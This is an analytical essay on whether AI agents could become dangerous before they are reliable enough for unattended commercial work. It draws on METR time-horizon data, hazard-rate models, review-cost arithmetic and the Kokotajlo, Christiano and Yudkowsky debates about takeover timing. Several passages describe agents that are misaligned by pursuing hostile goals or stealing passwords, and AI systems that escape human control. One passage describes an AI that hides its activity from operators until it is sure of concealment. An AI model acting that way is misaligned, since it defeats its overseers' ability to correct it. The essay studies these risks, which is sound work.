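# The march of nines: could AI agents become dangerous before they are reliable enough to trust with commercial work?

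## The claim, its premises and its terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or accounting software, without a person directing each step. How much an agent's mistakes matter depends on the job. If an agent that succeeds half the time closes a small firm's books every month with nobody checking, the chance that it gets ten months in a row right is one in 1,024. The owner cannot tell which months are right without redoing the work, so the agent saves her nothing. If an agent with the same success rate tries to break into the computer networks of ten companies, the chance that it gets into at least one is 1,023 in 1,024.

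This arithmetic overstates the intruder's chances, because it treats the ten attempts as independent and assumes that nobody notices a failed attempt and responds. But it does show an asymmetry, which is the basis for the claim that AI agents could become dangerous well before they are reliable enough for ordinary office work. If the claim is right, people should not expect agents to take over unattended jobs before they become dangerous.

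Engineers count reliability in nines. One nine is 90% success, two nines 99% and three nines 99.9%, so each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Trusted autonomy is commercial use in which an agent's output takes effect without a person checking it, such as when it sends an invoice or makes a payment. A task's commercial threshold is the reliability at which a business gains by dropping human review. The harm threshold is the reliability at which an agent pursuing a given harmful aim has a serious chance of achieving it. Both thresholds vary from task to task.

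An agent is misaligned if it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. This includes an agent with a hostile goal and an agent that steals a password to reach a harmless one. An agent that deletes the wrong database because it misread a file name is unreliable rather than misaligned. The database's owner may not care about the distinction, and researchers at Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, argue that unreliable behaviour is a security vulnerability even without an adversary. The distinction still matters here because greater reliability makes blunders rarer but makes a misaligned agent more dangerous.

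### The argument in five steps

1. Businesses will not let agents work unattended until the agents have many nines.
2. Each further nine is slow to win.
3. Some grave harms need few nines, or none.
4. Agents will therefore cross the harm threshold before they cross the commercial one.
5. By then some agents are misaligned, and those agents have the access they need.

Each of the first three steps has some merit. On step 1, Brooker (2026) sorts agents by how often users meet defects and how serious those defects are, and expects agents with frequent and serious defects to find almost no users beyond a few enthusiasts. That seems right about the worst agents, but it does not show that most work needs many nines. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Why I take short timelines seriously* answered a worry about reliability by listing places where a 1% failure rate would be tolerable: shops after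 closing time, sealed-off sections of warehouses, and mines with only robots in them. He guessed that such uses could cover between a quarter and a half of the world economy. He did not show how he reached that figure, but he is right that some work can tolerate such failures, so step 1 applies only to tasks where an unnoticed error is expensive.

Step 2 is called the "march of nines", a term that Zabihi (2025), in *The March of Nines*, credits to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) provides some evidence for this step by measuring reliability as a property separate from capability. According to AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, which announced that work, tests of 14 models on two benchmarks showed only modest gains in reliability over nearly two years of rapid progress in capability. The announcement calls the findings tentative.

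The usual support for step 3 comes from computer security. Willison, in *How to stop AI's lethal trifecta*, holds that in application security "99% is a failing grade", since an attacker will find the 1% that gets through. He is writing about people who attack AI systems, who can probe patiently, learn from each refusal and choose their moment. His remark shows that a defence with two nines is weak against such an attacker, but not whether an agent that fails half the time can do the same probing.

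Even if steps 1 to 3 are all true, step 4 does not follow. Steps 1 and 3 compare two success rates, 99% or more against perhaps 10%, but a success rate means little without knowing the task. A simple example uses the constant-hazard model, which assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing fatally in every unit of task time. Suppose the commercial task is processing an invoice, which takes a skilled person ten minutes and has a threshold of 99%, while the harmful task has a threshold of 10%. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time over ten minutes, it succeeds on a task *n* times as long with probability 0.99 to the power *n*. This falls to 10% when *n* is about 229, which makes the task about 38 hours long. So if the harmful task takes a skilled person more than 38 hours, and is otherwise no harder, the agent will be reliable enough to process invoices unsupervised before it has a one-in-ten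 chance of doing the harm, even though the harmful task has the lower threshold.

A higher reliability threshold for commercial work moves the crossover to a longer harmful task. If the threshold for the invoice is 99.9%, the harmful task can take up to about 384 hours, nearly ten working weeks, before the order flips. Raising the success rate required for the harmful task has the opposite effect. With thresholds of 99% for the invoice and 50% for the harmful task, the crossover is at eleven and a half hours.

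The tasks may also differ in difficulty. The calculation gave the agent the same failure rate per hour at both, and there is no reason to expect that. An agent that seldom makes mistakes when it reconciles accounts may make them constantly when it has to lie to a suspicious administrator. The difference could also run the other way, if breaking into a badly kept network is easier, hour for hour, than satisfying a tax inspector. Step 4 therefore needs the extra premise that the two thresholds concern tasks of similar length and difficulty, or at least that the harmful task is not so much longer or harder as to cancel the gap between the thresholds. Only some pairs of tasks will satisfy that premise.

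The first four steps don't support step 5, because error rates don't measure aims. All four could be true in a world where every agent could rob a bank but none tried to, and no misaligned agent would do any harm there. Misuse doesn't depend on step 5, since a person who directs an agent to rob a bank supplies the aim. Access is another difficulty, because the distrust described in step 1 may keep agents from getting passwords or using payment systems.

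### Harm, catastrophe and loss of control

"Grave harms" in step 3 covers three kinds of event. An ordinary harm damages particular people or organisations, most of whom recover, as when a customer database is stolen or a hospital loses its computers for a week. A catastrophe kills or ruins more people than the usual institutions can cope with. Loss of human control means that people can no longer stop or correct AI systems that work against them. A catastrophe and a loss of control can happen separately. An engineered epidemic could leave people as much in charge of their computers as before, and people could lose control without anything visibly breaking at the time. Writers often overlook this and treat the three as degrees of severity, so they count evidence of ordinary harm as evidence for loss of control.

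They also require different degrees of reliability. A single theft takes only one success among many attempts. Keeping people from regaining control is continuous work, and a lapse on any day may undo everything done before, so the agent would need to be reliable more in the way a bookkeeper is than a burglar. It would also need to do physical work. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation between two writers, the more sceptical speaker argues that replacing people would require humanoid robots, and that going from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones would take 10 to 20 years. The other speaker replies that factories already make humanoid robots by the thousand, though she grants that they are not very useful yet. If the sceptic is even roughly right, AI systems will depend on people for electricity and spare parts for a long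 time. Step 3 is therefore most plausible for ordinary harm and least plausible for a lasting loss of control.

### The older form of the argument

The thought that danger might come before usefulness is older than today's agents. Its earlier versions concerned economic growth.

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) objected to forecasters using world output to estimate when powerful AI will arrive. They commonly inferred that it must be at least five years away, because otherwise it would already be adding to growth. Kokotajlo argued that the date that matters for safety is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. One set of AI capabilities will speed up growth after some delay, and some set may also bring about the point of no return after a delay of its own. He saw no reason to expect the two dates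 to coincide unless the sets are closely related and the delays similar, and he put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks they will.

Kokotajlo then listed ways in which the point of no return could come before AI accelerates economic growth. To speed up a whole economy, AI must be cheaper than the many workers it replaces, whereas a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to serve as the power behind a political faction. Economic change can also be slower than a seizure of power, since new products need testing, factories and a fight with established firms, while Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Instead of conquering anything, an AI might only have to persuade the authorities to go on ignoring a small group of worried researchers. Kokotajlo added that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, though none could accelerate world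 growth. As a historical parallel, he pointed to the European powers, which ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, although world growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett added an economic argument for the same view. Technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo required costly restructuring, and such technologies can lower output at first.

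This shows that the two dates can differ. It is weaker evidence of their order, since the list contains only scenarios in which the point of no return comes first. Kokotajlo himself calls the arguments inconclusive, accepts that the point of no return could arrive years after growth accelerates, and warns against relying on the analogy with empire. In a later review of his essay, he stood by it and held that the point of no return will *probably* come first. He also reported that Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, remained unconvinced. Christiano argued that AI products will have far shorter development cycles than past products, so firms can deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better system exists.

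Christiano set out the opposing view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year, so the economy would change greatly and visibly before anything stranger happened. In September 2021 he argued over this view at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is among the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the dangers of AI.

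Christiano argued that developers optimise AI for usefulness, and that things people optimise for tend to improve steadily. A slightly worse AI would come before an incredibly powerful one, and it would already be worth a fortune, so somebody would build and sell it. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large gain in programming speed "before the end times". In each field AI output would at some point match human output, and the impact of AI might then take about a year to double, rather than weeks. By the time the really dangerous systems were within reach, their makers would be competing with an industry that had spent trillions on the same technology and had already made the easy gains. Earlier systems could do nearly as well as any world-ending prototype. If one system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years before could have done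 so in a month, and the earlier system would have been the one to take off. Christiano also argued that if a world-ending system can appear out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should too, and he saw no sign of such jumps. He thought it very likely that the world would see a year of 10% economic growth before any catastrophe.

He acknowledged that he would be wrong if people could not or would not use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing. A sudden takeoff would then be very likely.

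Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until the world ended abruptly. He thought regulation and institutional inertia keep modest improvements from having much effect on the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, for example, achieves little if the delay is in getting permission to sell it. He also thought that turning a prototype into a commercial product takes so much work that the most advanced prototypes will be well ahead of anything on the market. He imagined a company whose technology could both end the world and drive a car, but whose car would not be due for approval until a few years after the world had ended. Christiano answered that self-driving cars would probably be on the roads in large numbers by then, and that the question was whether the company could put its improvements into those cars.

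Yudkowsky's other reason is that smooth progress in a technology can have abrupt effects. Raising a nuclear pile's neutron multiplication factor from 0.999 to 1.001 turns a reaction that dies down into one that runs away. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a tenth of the impact. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing from its operators would not attack, because it would expect to be caught, but it would attack if it were sure of hiding everything.

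The two men found it hard to turn any of this into a bet because they agreed about much of what would happen before the end. Yudkowsky allowed that 10% growth plainly due to AI would look like Christiano's forecast coming true, though his own model did not rule it out. On the evidence they offered, Christiano has the stronger argument about products such as software, which face few obstacles to being sold once they work. Yudkowsky's point about permission is stronger for medicines, houses and cars.

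Kokotajlo attributes the commercial delay to cost and the time it takes to build things, and Yudkowsky attributes it mostly to regulators. Neither this exchange nor Kokotajlo's essay is about error rates. On reliability, Yudkowsky's example of concealment counts against step 3, because the AI he describes holds back until it is almost certain of success.

The comment thread under *Why I take short timelines seriously* comes closest to stating the reliability version of the argument. One commenter cited the difficulty of getting from 99% reliability to "the necessary 99.9999%" for productive work as a reason general AI might not arrive within ten years. Another asked why that would prevent it, since the result would be a system with high skill and low reliability. A further reply argued that it doesn't matter whether anyone wants to employ such a system if it can employ itself, which doesn't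 require meeting an employer's standards. This is the core of steps 1 to 4, without figures or any mention of task length or step 5. The full argument seems to have no single author. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky supplied the order of events, Karpathy and the engineers supplied the slow climb through the nines, and computer security supplied the idea that the side needing only one success has the advantage.

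## Why each further nine takes about as much work as the last

### The self-driving precedent

The claim that each further nine is slow to achieve comes from experience with self-driving cars. Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, described the march of nines in October 2025 in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In about 2014, a friend at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, got him a ride around Palo Alto in one of its cars. The ride was perfect, and he thought the technology was nearly ready. Eleven years later, he told Patel it was still nowhere near done.

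He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine, and that the second, third, fourth and fifth are each "a constant amount of work". He guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. He expects the same pattern wherever failures do serious harm. That includes production software, where one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data, but not casual programming.

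Karpathy said that each nine takes the same amount of work, but people often retell this as a claim that each takes more than all the earlier ones put together. If every nine takes one unit of work, five nines take five units. If the work instead doubles with each nine, from 1 unit to 2, 4, 8 and 16, five nines take 31. The retelling may come from how progress looks to a user. Out of 1,000 jobs, an agent with one nine fails 100. The second nine removes 90 of those failures and the third removes only nine more, so the same work produces a tenth of the visible improvement.

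This is one engineer's recollection of one field, and he was unsure of the number of nines. The delay also had other causes. Patel pointed out that by October 2025 thousands of cars were driving themselves. Karpathy replied that the deployments were still minimal because the cars did not pay for themselves, and that remote staff probably helped them more than passengers realised, though he admitted that he knew nothing about the specifics of Waymo's system. He also mentioned law and insurance. The precedent shows that more than ten years can separate a perfect demonstration from an ordinary service, but not how much of that time was spent on reliability.

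Patel also objected that much of the work on self-driving went into perception and common sense, such as knowing what to do when somebody in the road waves the car down. Language models already have these, he said, so putting an agent into a new line of work should be like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy doubted that language models already provide so much. They are still fallible and have many gaps, he said, and software engineering involves a wider range of tasks than driving. He conceded that purely digital products are far easier to change and spread than physical ones.

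Patel's objection is a good reason to expect agents to reach the first nine sooner than cars did, and perhaps to expect every nine to take less work. But it isn't a reason to expect the third nine to be easier than the second. Karpathy could be right that each nine takes about the same amount of work, even if that amount is much smaller for office work than for cars.

Karpathy soon changed his mind about the agents themselves. In the interview he had said that they did not work well enough to employ like an intern. A few months later, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, he said that they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, a piece about the podcaster Rob Wiblin's work on AI forecasts, calls this a complete reversal. The reversal was about how useful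 agents are, and he still wants a person to direct them and review what they produce, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is unrecognizable now that AI agents actually work*. Reviewed work does not need many nines, so his new opinion is compatible with the old argument. Roytburg (2026) reported in May, in *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding,’ defects*, that Karpathy had joined Anthropic, so he now comments on agents as an employee of a company that sells them.

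### The half-life of an agent

A simple model of failure leads to a numerical version of Karpathy's rule. If a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the task, then the agent succeeds with probability *p* to the power *n*. With 99% reliability per step, it finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. It needs 99.9% per step to finish 90% of the time, and 99.99% to finish 99% of the time. Each further nine on the whole task requires a tenth as many mistakes per step.

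In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) measured tasks by time instead of steps, because nobody can say how many steps there are in a task like closing a set of accounts. He used data from METR, a research organisation that gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and compares their success with how long skilled people need for the same tasks. METR summarises each agent by its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the agent completes at a stated success rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the agent itself may finish in ten minutes.

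Ord proposes the constant-hazard model from the invoice example above. Under this model, an agent's success rate decays exponentially with the length of the task, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

In symbols, the success rate on a task of length *t* is (1/2) to the power *t*/*h*, where *h* is the 50% horizon. Setting this equal to a required success rate *q* and solving for *t* gives

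horizon at success rate *q* = *h* × ln(1/*q*) / ln 2

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 80% the multiplier is 0.32. For 99% it is about 1/69 and for 99.9% about 1/693, so an agent with a 50% horizon of a full working week would have a 99% horizon of 35 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of three and a half minutes.

Each further nine of reliability therefore divides the horizon by about ten. For an agent to gain a nine on a task of fixed length, its 50% horizon has to grow about tenfold, which takes about 3.3 doublings. The third and fourth nines take the same number of doublings, and in that sense the model is consistent with Karpathy's claim that each nine takes about as much work as the last.

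METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. At that rate, about seven months per doubling, the 3.3 doublings needed for a nine take about 23 months, which happens to fall within Karpathy's range for Tesla. More recent agents have improved faster. The statistician Jonas Moss, in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, put the doubling time at about 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. At four months per doubling, a nine takes about 13 months.

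Karpathy was talking about the work each nine takes, which is not quite the same as thirteen months per nine. Developers have been spending more on computing every year, and in the interview Patel spoke of the world's supply of computing for AI growing tenfold within a year or two. If each doubling of the horizon needs a larger budget than the last, nines could arrive at regular intervals while each one cost more than the one before. The popular retelling would then be closer to the truth about money, though not about time.

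A forecaster can also get a much shorter doubling time by changing the measure. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* drops the fixed success rate and uses the longest task at which an agent is more reliable than the people METR tested. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. An employer choosing between an agent and a fallible employee might reasonably prefer this measure. But it gives no information about nines, because an agent can be more reliable than people on a long task at which both usually fail.

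### How well the half-life fits

The constant-hazard model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's original data, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise.

It fits Claude Opus 4.5 badly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's figures as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.09. The statistical model would have predicted an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The 50% figure is very uncertain. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026) about the limits of time horizons, gives a 95% range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. But even at 3.5 hours, the ratio would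 be only 0.13.

METR uses a different curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives its formula, a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, which leads to

horizon at success rate *q* = *h* × (1/*q* − 1) to the power 1/*β*

*β* is the steepness of the curve, which METR estimates separately for each agent. A low *β* means that success falls off gradually as tasks get longer. METR takes both of its published horizons from this curve, so we can calculate *β* for Opus 4.5 from its two figures. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, and (1/4) to the power 1/*β* must equal 27/289, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, which makes *β* about 0.58.

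On this curve a tenfold cut in the failure rate requires the 50% horizon to grow by a factor of 10 to the power 1/*β*, or about 51. That is 5.7 doublings per nine. At four months each they take about 23 months, against 13 on Ord's model. The gap between the two curves widens quickly towards high reliability:

| Success rate | Opus 4.5's horizon with a constant hazard | Opus 4.5's horizon on METR's curve |
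|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |
| 99.9% | 25 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

The last row mostly shows how far the curve extends beyond the tasks METR tested, since no office job takes only a tenth of a second.

The figure of 5.7 doublings is also specific to one agent. In METR's original paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies 3.3 to 4.3 doublings per nine. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted METR's older data and found a steepness of 1.07 for OpenAI's o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5, which imply about three. The 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 also predates March 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in its fitting method that had made every curve slightly too shallow and generally lowered 80% horizons. The mistake doesn't explain the whole discrepancy,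 though. METR's corrected horizons for the next model, Opus 4.6, are 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% and roughly 70 minutes at 80%, which still implies 5.6 doublings per nine.

A better explanation is that agents sometimes fail at very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks that take a person a few seconds, so even a handful of failures there makes the fitted curve shallower. METR tested this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The new horizons imply about 3.6 doublings per nine, so the failures on short tasks account for most of the difference between Opus 4.6 and the constant-hazard model.

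Those failures matter to an employer who wants three nines on ten-minute invoices. One of the alternative curves METR tried multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, which caps success at 99.5%. METR took the idea from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail at even trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 attempts. If agents have a similar ceiling, they can't do even the shortest tasks with three nines, however many times the 50% horizon doubles. Developers would have to raise the ceiling itself, and nobody has a trend line for how quickly that happens.

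Under both main formulas, every nine past the first few takes the same number of doublings, because the failure rate on short tasks is roughly proportional to task length raised to some fixed power. This pattern comes from the shape of the curves rather than from the data, which contain almost no information at high reliability. The formulas therefore show that Karpathy's rule is to be expected from simple kinds of failure, but they are not independent evidence for it.

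### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

METR publishes horizons only at 50% and 80%. Telling 99% reliability from 98% takes a great many tasks, because failures are rare at both levels. METR's post on limitations estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. The current suite has 228 tasks in total, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The tasks would have to be diverse because an agent may handle 300 similar invoices perfectly and fail on the first one in a foreign currency.

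The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% of them had a broken test or an ambiguous instruction, a flawless agent would score 98%, and METR would have to report its 99% horizon as zero. At today's level of reliability, the relevant tasks would be very short, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that it is hard to design very short tasks and to measure how long people take on them.

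METR expects the unmeasured horizons to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% are so alike. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR fits only two numbers per agent. That is too few to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so the 80% horizon is not measured independently of the 50% horizon. An agent's 80% horizon can even fall when the agent gets better at the hardest tasks.

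Statisticians also disagree about the 80% horizon. Tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, so Moss estimated two 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. His estimate was 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but less than one minute on tasks drawn at random, because the hard ones lower the average success rate. METR's own figure was 15 minutes. Researchers connected with METR replied that its curve already pools easy and hard tasks, and Moss accepted that he had misdescribed its method. One of these researchers, a statistician, had built a similar model, which gave 80% horizons for recent agents about twice as long as METR's. Careful people's estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more at 80%, so their extrapolations to 99% deserve very little trust.

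Every calculation above starts from the 50% horizon, which has problems too. The LessWrong essay *How to game the METR plot* objected that much of the progress of 2025 rested on the 14 tasks that take people one to four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks and none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and the curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* pointed out that Opus 4.5 succeeded on a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks but about half of those between four and sixteen hours. A curve that falls with task length cannot fit that pattern. The most likely explanation is that the longer tasks happened to suit the model.

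METR has since added tasks, but it timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, and estimated times for the other 26. By its own analysis, such estimates are often off by a factor of two or three. In May 2026 it added a warning that the suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The four-month doubling time therefore describes the recent past, and METR's present tasks are now too short to confirm that it continues.

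Nearly all the tasks are technical, too. When METR applied its method to work that involves looking at a screen and operating ordinary software, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the agents had poor visual perception. That is a difference of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so under the constant-hazard model, an agent that moves from programming to using accounting software on screen loses between one and a half and two nines.

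### Error correction and uneven difficulty

In both formulas, an agent's failure rate is a smooth function of how long a task takes a person. This assumption can fail if agents repair their own mistakes or if tasks of equal length are not equally hard. These two possibilities are hard to distinguish using METR's data.

Ord's model assumes that a single mistake makes the whole task fail, so it does not fit an agent that notices a wrong figure and goes back to fix it. It does not fit people either. In METR's tests, people succeeded about half the time on tasks that took an hour and a half. If their chance of failing in each minute were constant, they would succeed on about 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, which last eight half-lives, but they succeeded on over 20%. Ord suggested in 2025 that people might be better at correcting earlier errors.

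Hamilton (2026) examined this with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use for risks that change with time. The hazard is constant if the curve's shape parameter, *κ*, is 1. If *κ* is below 1, the hazard declines the longer something survives. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading agents and about 0.37 for people. He interprets this to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to survive the first few minutes seldom fails later, whereas agents keep making random errors. More capable agents had a lower hazard overall, but *κ* did not improve with capability.

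This persuaded Ord to drop his assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026. For any given 50% horizon, a declining hazard makes an agent better at very long tasks than his old model predicted, but worse at short ones, because more of the failures come early. High nines are therefore harder to reach. On a Weibull curve, each further nine takes 3.3/*κ* doublings, or about 5.5 at *κ* = 0.6, which Ord considers typical. He also calculated that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's. Hamilton had found that the two curves fit the data about equally well, so Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

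Uneven difficulty can produce the same pattern without any error correction. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes, and half are hard, with a half-life of ten minutes. The agent succeeds on 75% of ten-minute tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, that figure would imply a 5% success rate on 100-minute tasks. The agent instead succeeds on 47% of them, because it still completes nearly all the easy ones. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on, although its hazard on each task is constant. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao has now proved that every logistic horizon curve with a steepness of 1 or less could have come from such a mixture, so no amount of data of this kind can show that hazards decline.

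Zhao addresses this problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard on each task is constant, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at a task twice as long. Two successes are rarer than that if the hazard declines and more common if it rises. In METR's data, no agent's results pointed clearly to a declining hazard. For the five strongest agents in the older data, they pointed to a rising one, as expected if mistakes compound. The newer data are less clear. Zhao's stricter comparison, which uses only runs from separate batches, pointed to a rising hazard for three of the five agents it could cover. When he kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, the results pointed to a rising hazard for none of ten agents.

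These results depend on assumptions that we cannot test with METR's data, including that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. Zhao also points out that a rising hazard looks the same as difficulty for agents growing faster than the time tasks take a person. Telling the two apart would require running agents repeatedly on the same task cut to several lengths. Still, Zhao has removed the main support for the claim that an agent's hazard falls as it works through a task, and with it Ord's reason for abandoning a constant hazard.

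METR has direct evidence that difficulty is uneven. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The work needed to add a nine therefore depends on whether failures are random. If an agent fails at random 10% of the time and somebody can recognise a wrong answer, a single retry raises its success rate to 99%, so the second nine takes one extra run. But retrying doesn't help on the tasks that GPT-5 always fails, and the average success rate over all tasks will stay low until a better model can do them.

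Reliability on any one task, however, may improve faster than the average suggests. In Zhao's model, each further nine on a single task takes 3.3 doublings multiplied by a factor that he estimates from the repeated runs. For the strongest agents, his middle estimates of this factor are about 0.4 in the older data and 0.5 in the newer. A nine would then take between one and two doublings, or five to seven months at the recent rate. This assumes that his estimates are right and that better models lengthen every horizon in the same proportion. A firm can also choose which tasks to give an agent, rather than drawing them at random from METR's suite. If it can find out beforehand which invoices the agent always gets right, for example, it can have its nines on those without waiting for the average to improve.

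## How much reliability unattended commercial work needs

### When checking stops paying for itself

A firm that has an agent process its invoices can pay somebody to check them. The checking is worth the money as long as it costs less than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose that review costs *r* per task and catches every error, and that an error nobody catches costs *L*. If the agent fails on a fraction *f* of its tasks, dropping review saves *r* on each task and loses *f* × *L* on average. The firm therefore gains by dropping review when

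*f* < *r*/*L*

If reviewing a task costs $10 and an uncaught error costs $10,000, skipping review saves money only if the agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, which is three nines. If an error costs only $10, review never pays for itself, so the agent needs no nines. For a fixed review cost, every tenfold increase in the cost of an error adds one nine to the commercial threshold.

So there is no single commercial threshold. The Princeton researchers who tested agents' reliability wrote in AI as Normal Technology that autonomous work in high-stakes settings requires three to five nines, and they doubted that agents built on language models were on track to reach it. Their submission to the US standards agency NIST, Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), gives the same range for critical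 infrastructure. The researchers don't derive the range. If review costs $10 a task, the range corresponds to errors that cost between $10,000 and $1 million, which seems reasonable for large payments and far too strict for most email.

The formula is too simple in several ways, some of which lower the reliability a firm needs while others raise it. If reviewers catch only half the errors, review is worth half as much, and the firm in the first example can stop reviewing once the agent is 99.8% reliable. But an agent's errors may come in batches. A thousand copies of an agent that misread a tax rule can get a thousand returns wrong on the same day, where a person making the same mistake would get one client's return wrong. Failures that recur across copies or attempts because they share a cause are called correlated failures. A firm that could absorb a $10,000 loss every few months might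 not survive a thousand of them at once, so it will want more nines than its average loss alone would justify.

Review can also cost as much as the work itself, as it did for the small firm's owner in the opening example. Her real choice is between the agent and a bookkeeper. If a person charges *w* for a task and fails at rate *h*, and the agent costs *a*, the unattended agent is the cheaper choice when

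*f* < *h* + (*w* − *a*)/*L*

Suppose the bookkeeper charges $400 a month, the agent costs $20 a month, and a serious mistake costs $5,000. If the bookkeeper makes a serious mistake in one month out of 100, the agent is cheaper overall as long as it makes one in fewer than 8.6% of months. An agent that avoided serious mistakes in 92% of months, compared with the bookkeeper's 99%, would still save her money.

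Firms can also reduce *L* without waiting for *f* to fall. In TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* (2026), Jonathan Lebert of the consultancy Booz Allen recommends keeping agents inside fixed workflows, where conventional software validates and carries out each action and people can reverse it. If a bank holds every payment for a day so that a firm can recall most of the wrong ones, an error that used to cost $10,000 might cost $100. The threshold would then fall from three nines to one. On the estimates in the previous section, gaining those two nines by improving the agent would take between two and four years.

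Some costs are hard to reduce this way. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and the airline refused to pay it. As *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* recounts, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages.

### Pilots, drivers and surgeons

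When an error kills people, the threshold is much higher. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or nine nines for each hour. They grade failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic and set stricter probability limits for more severe grades, much as the formula requires more nines when *L* is larger.

Agents are a long way from the strictest grade. Under the constant-hazard model, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of about 12 hours means an average of one failure every 17 hours of task time, nearly eight nines short of the aviation target. The comparison is unfair, though, because most of the agent's failures are wrong answers rather than anything comparable to a plane crash.

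People do seem to reach such standards. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022) argues this from rough estimates. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles, so if a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, about one decision in ten billion is fatal. Similar reasoning gives one in a billion for airline pilots and one in 60 million for cosmetic surgeons, assuming each flight offers 100 chances to crash and each operation 200 chances to kill the patient. By comparison, the best models at reading handwritten digits made about one error in 1,000.

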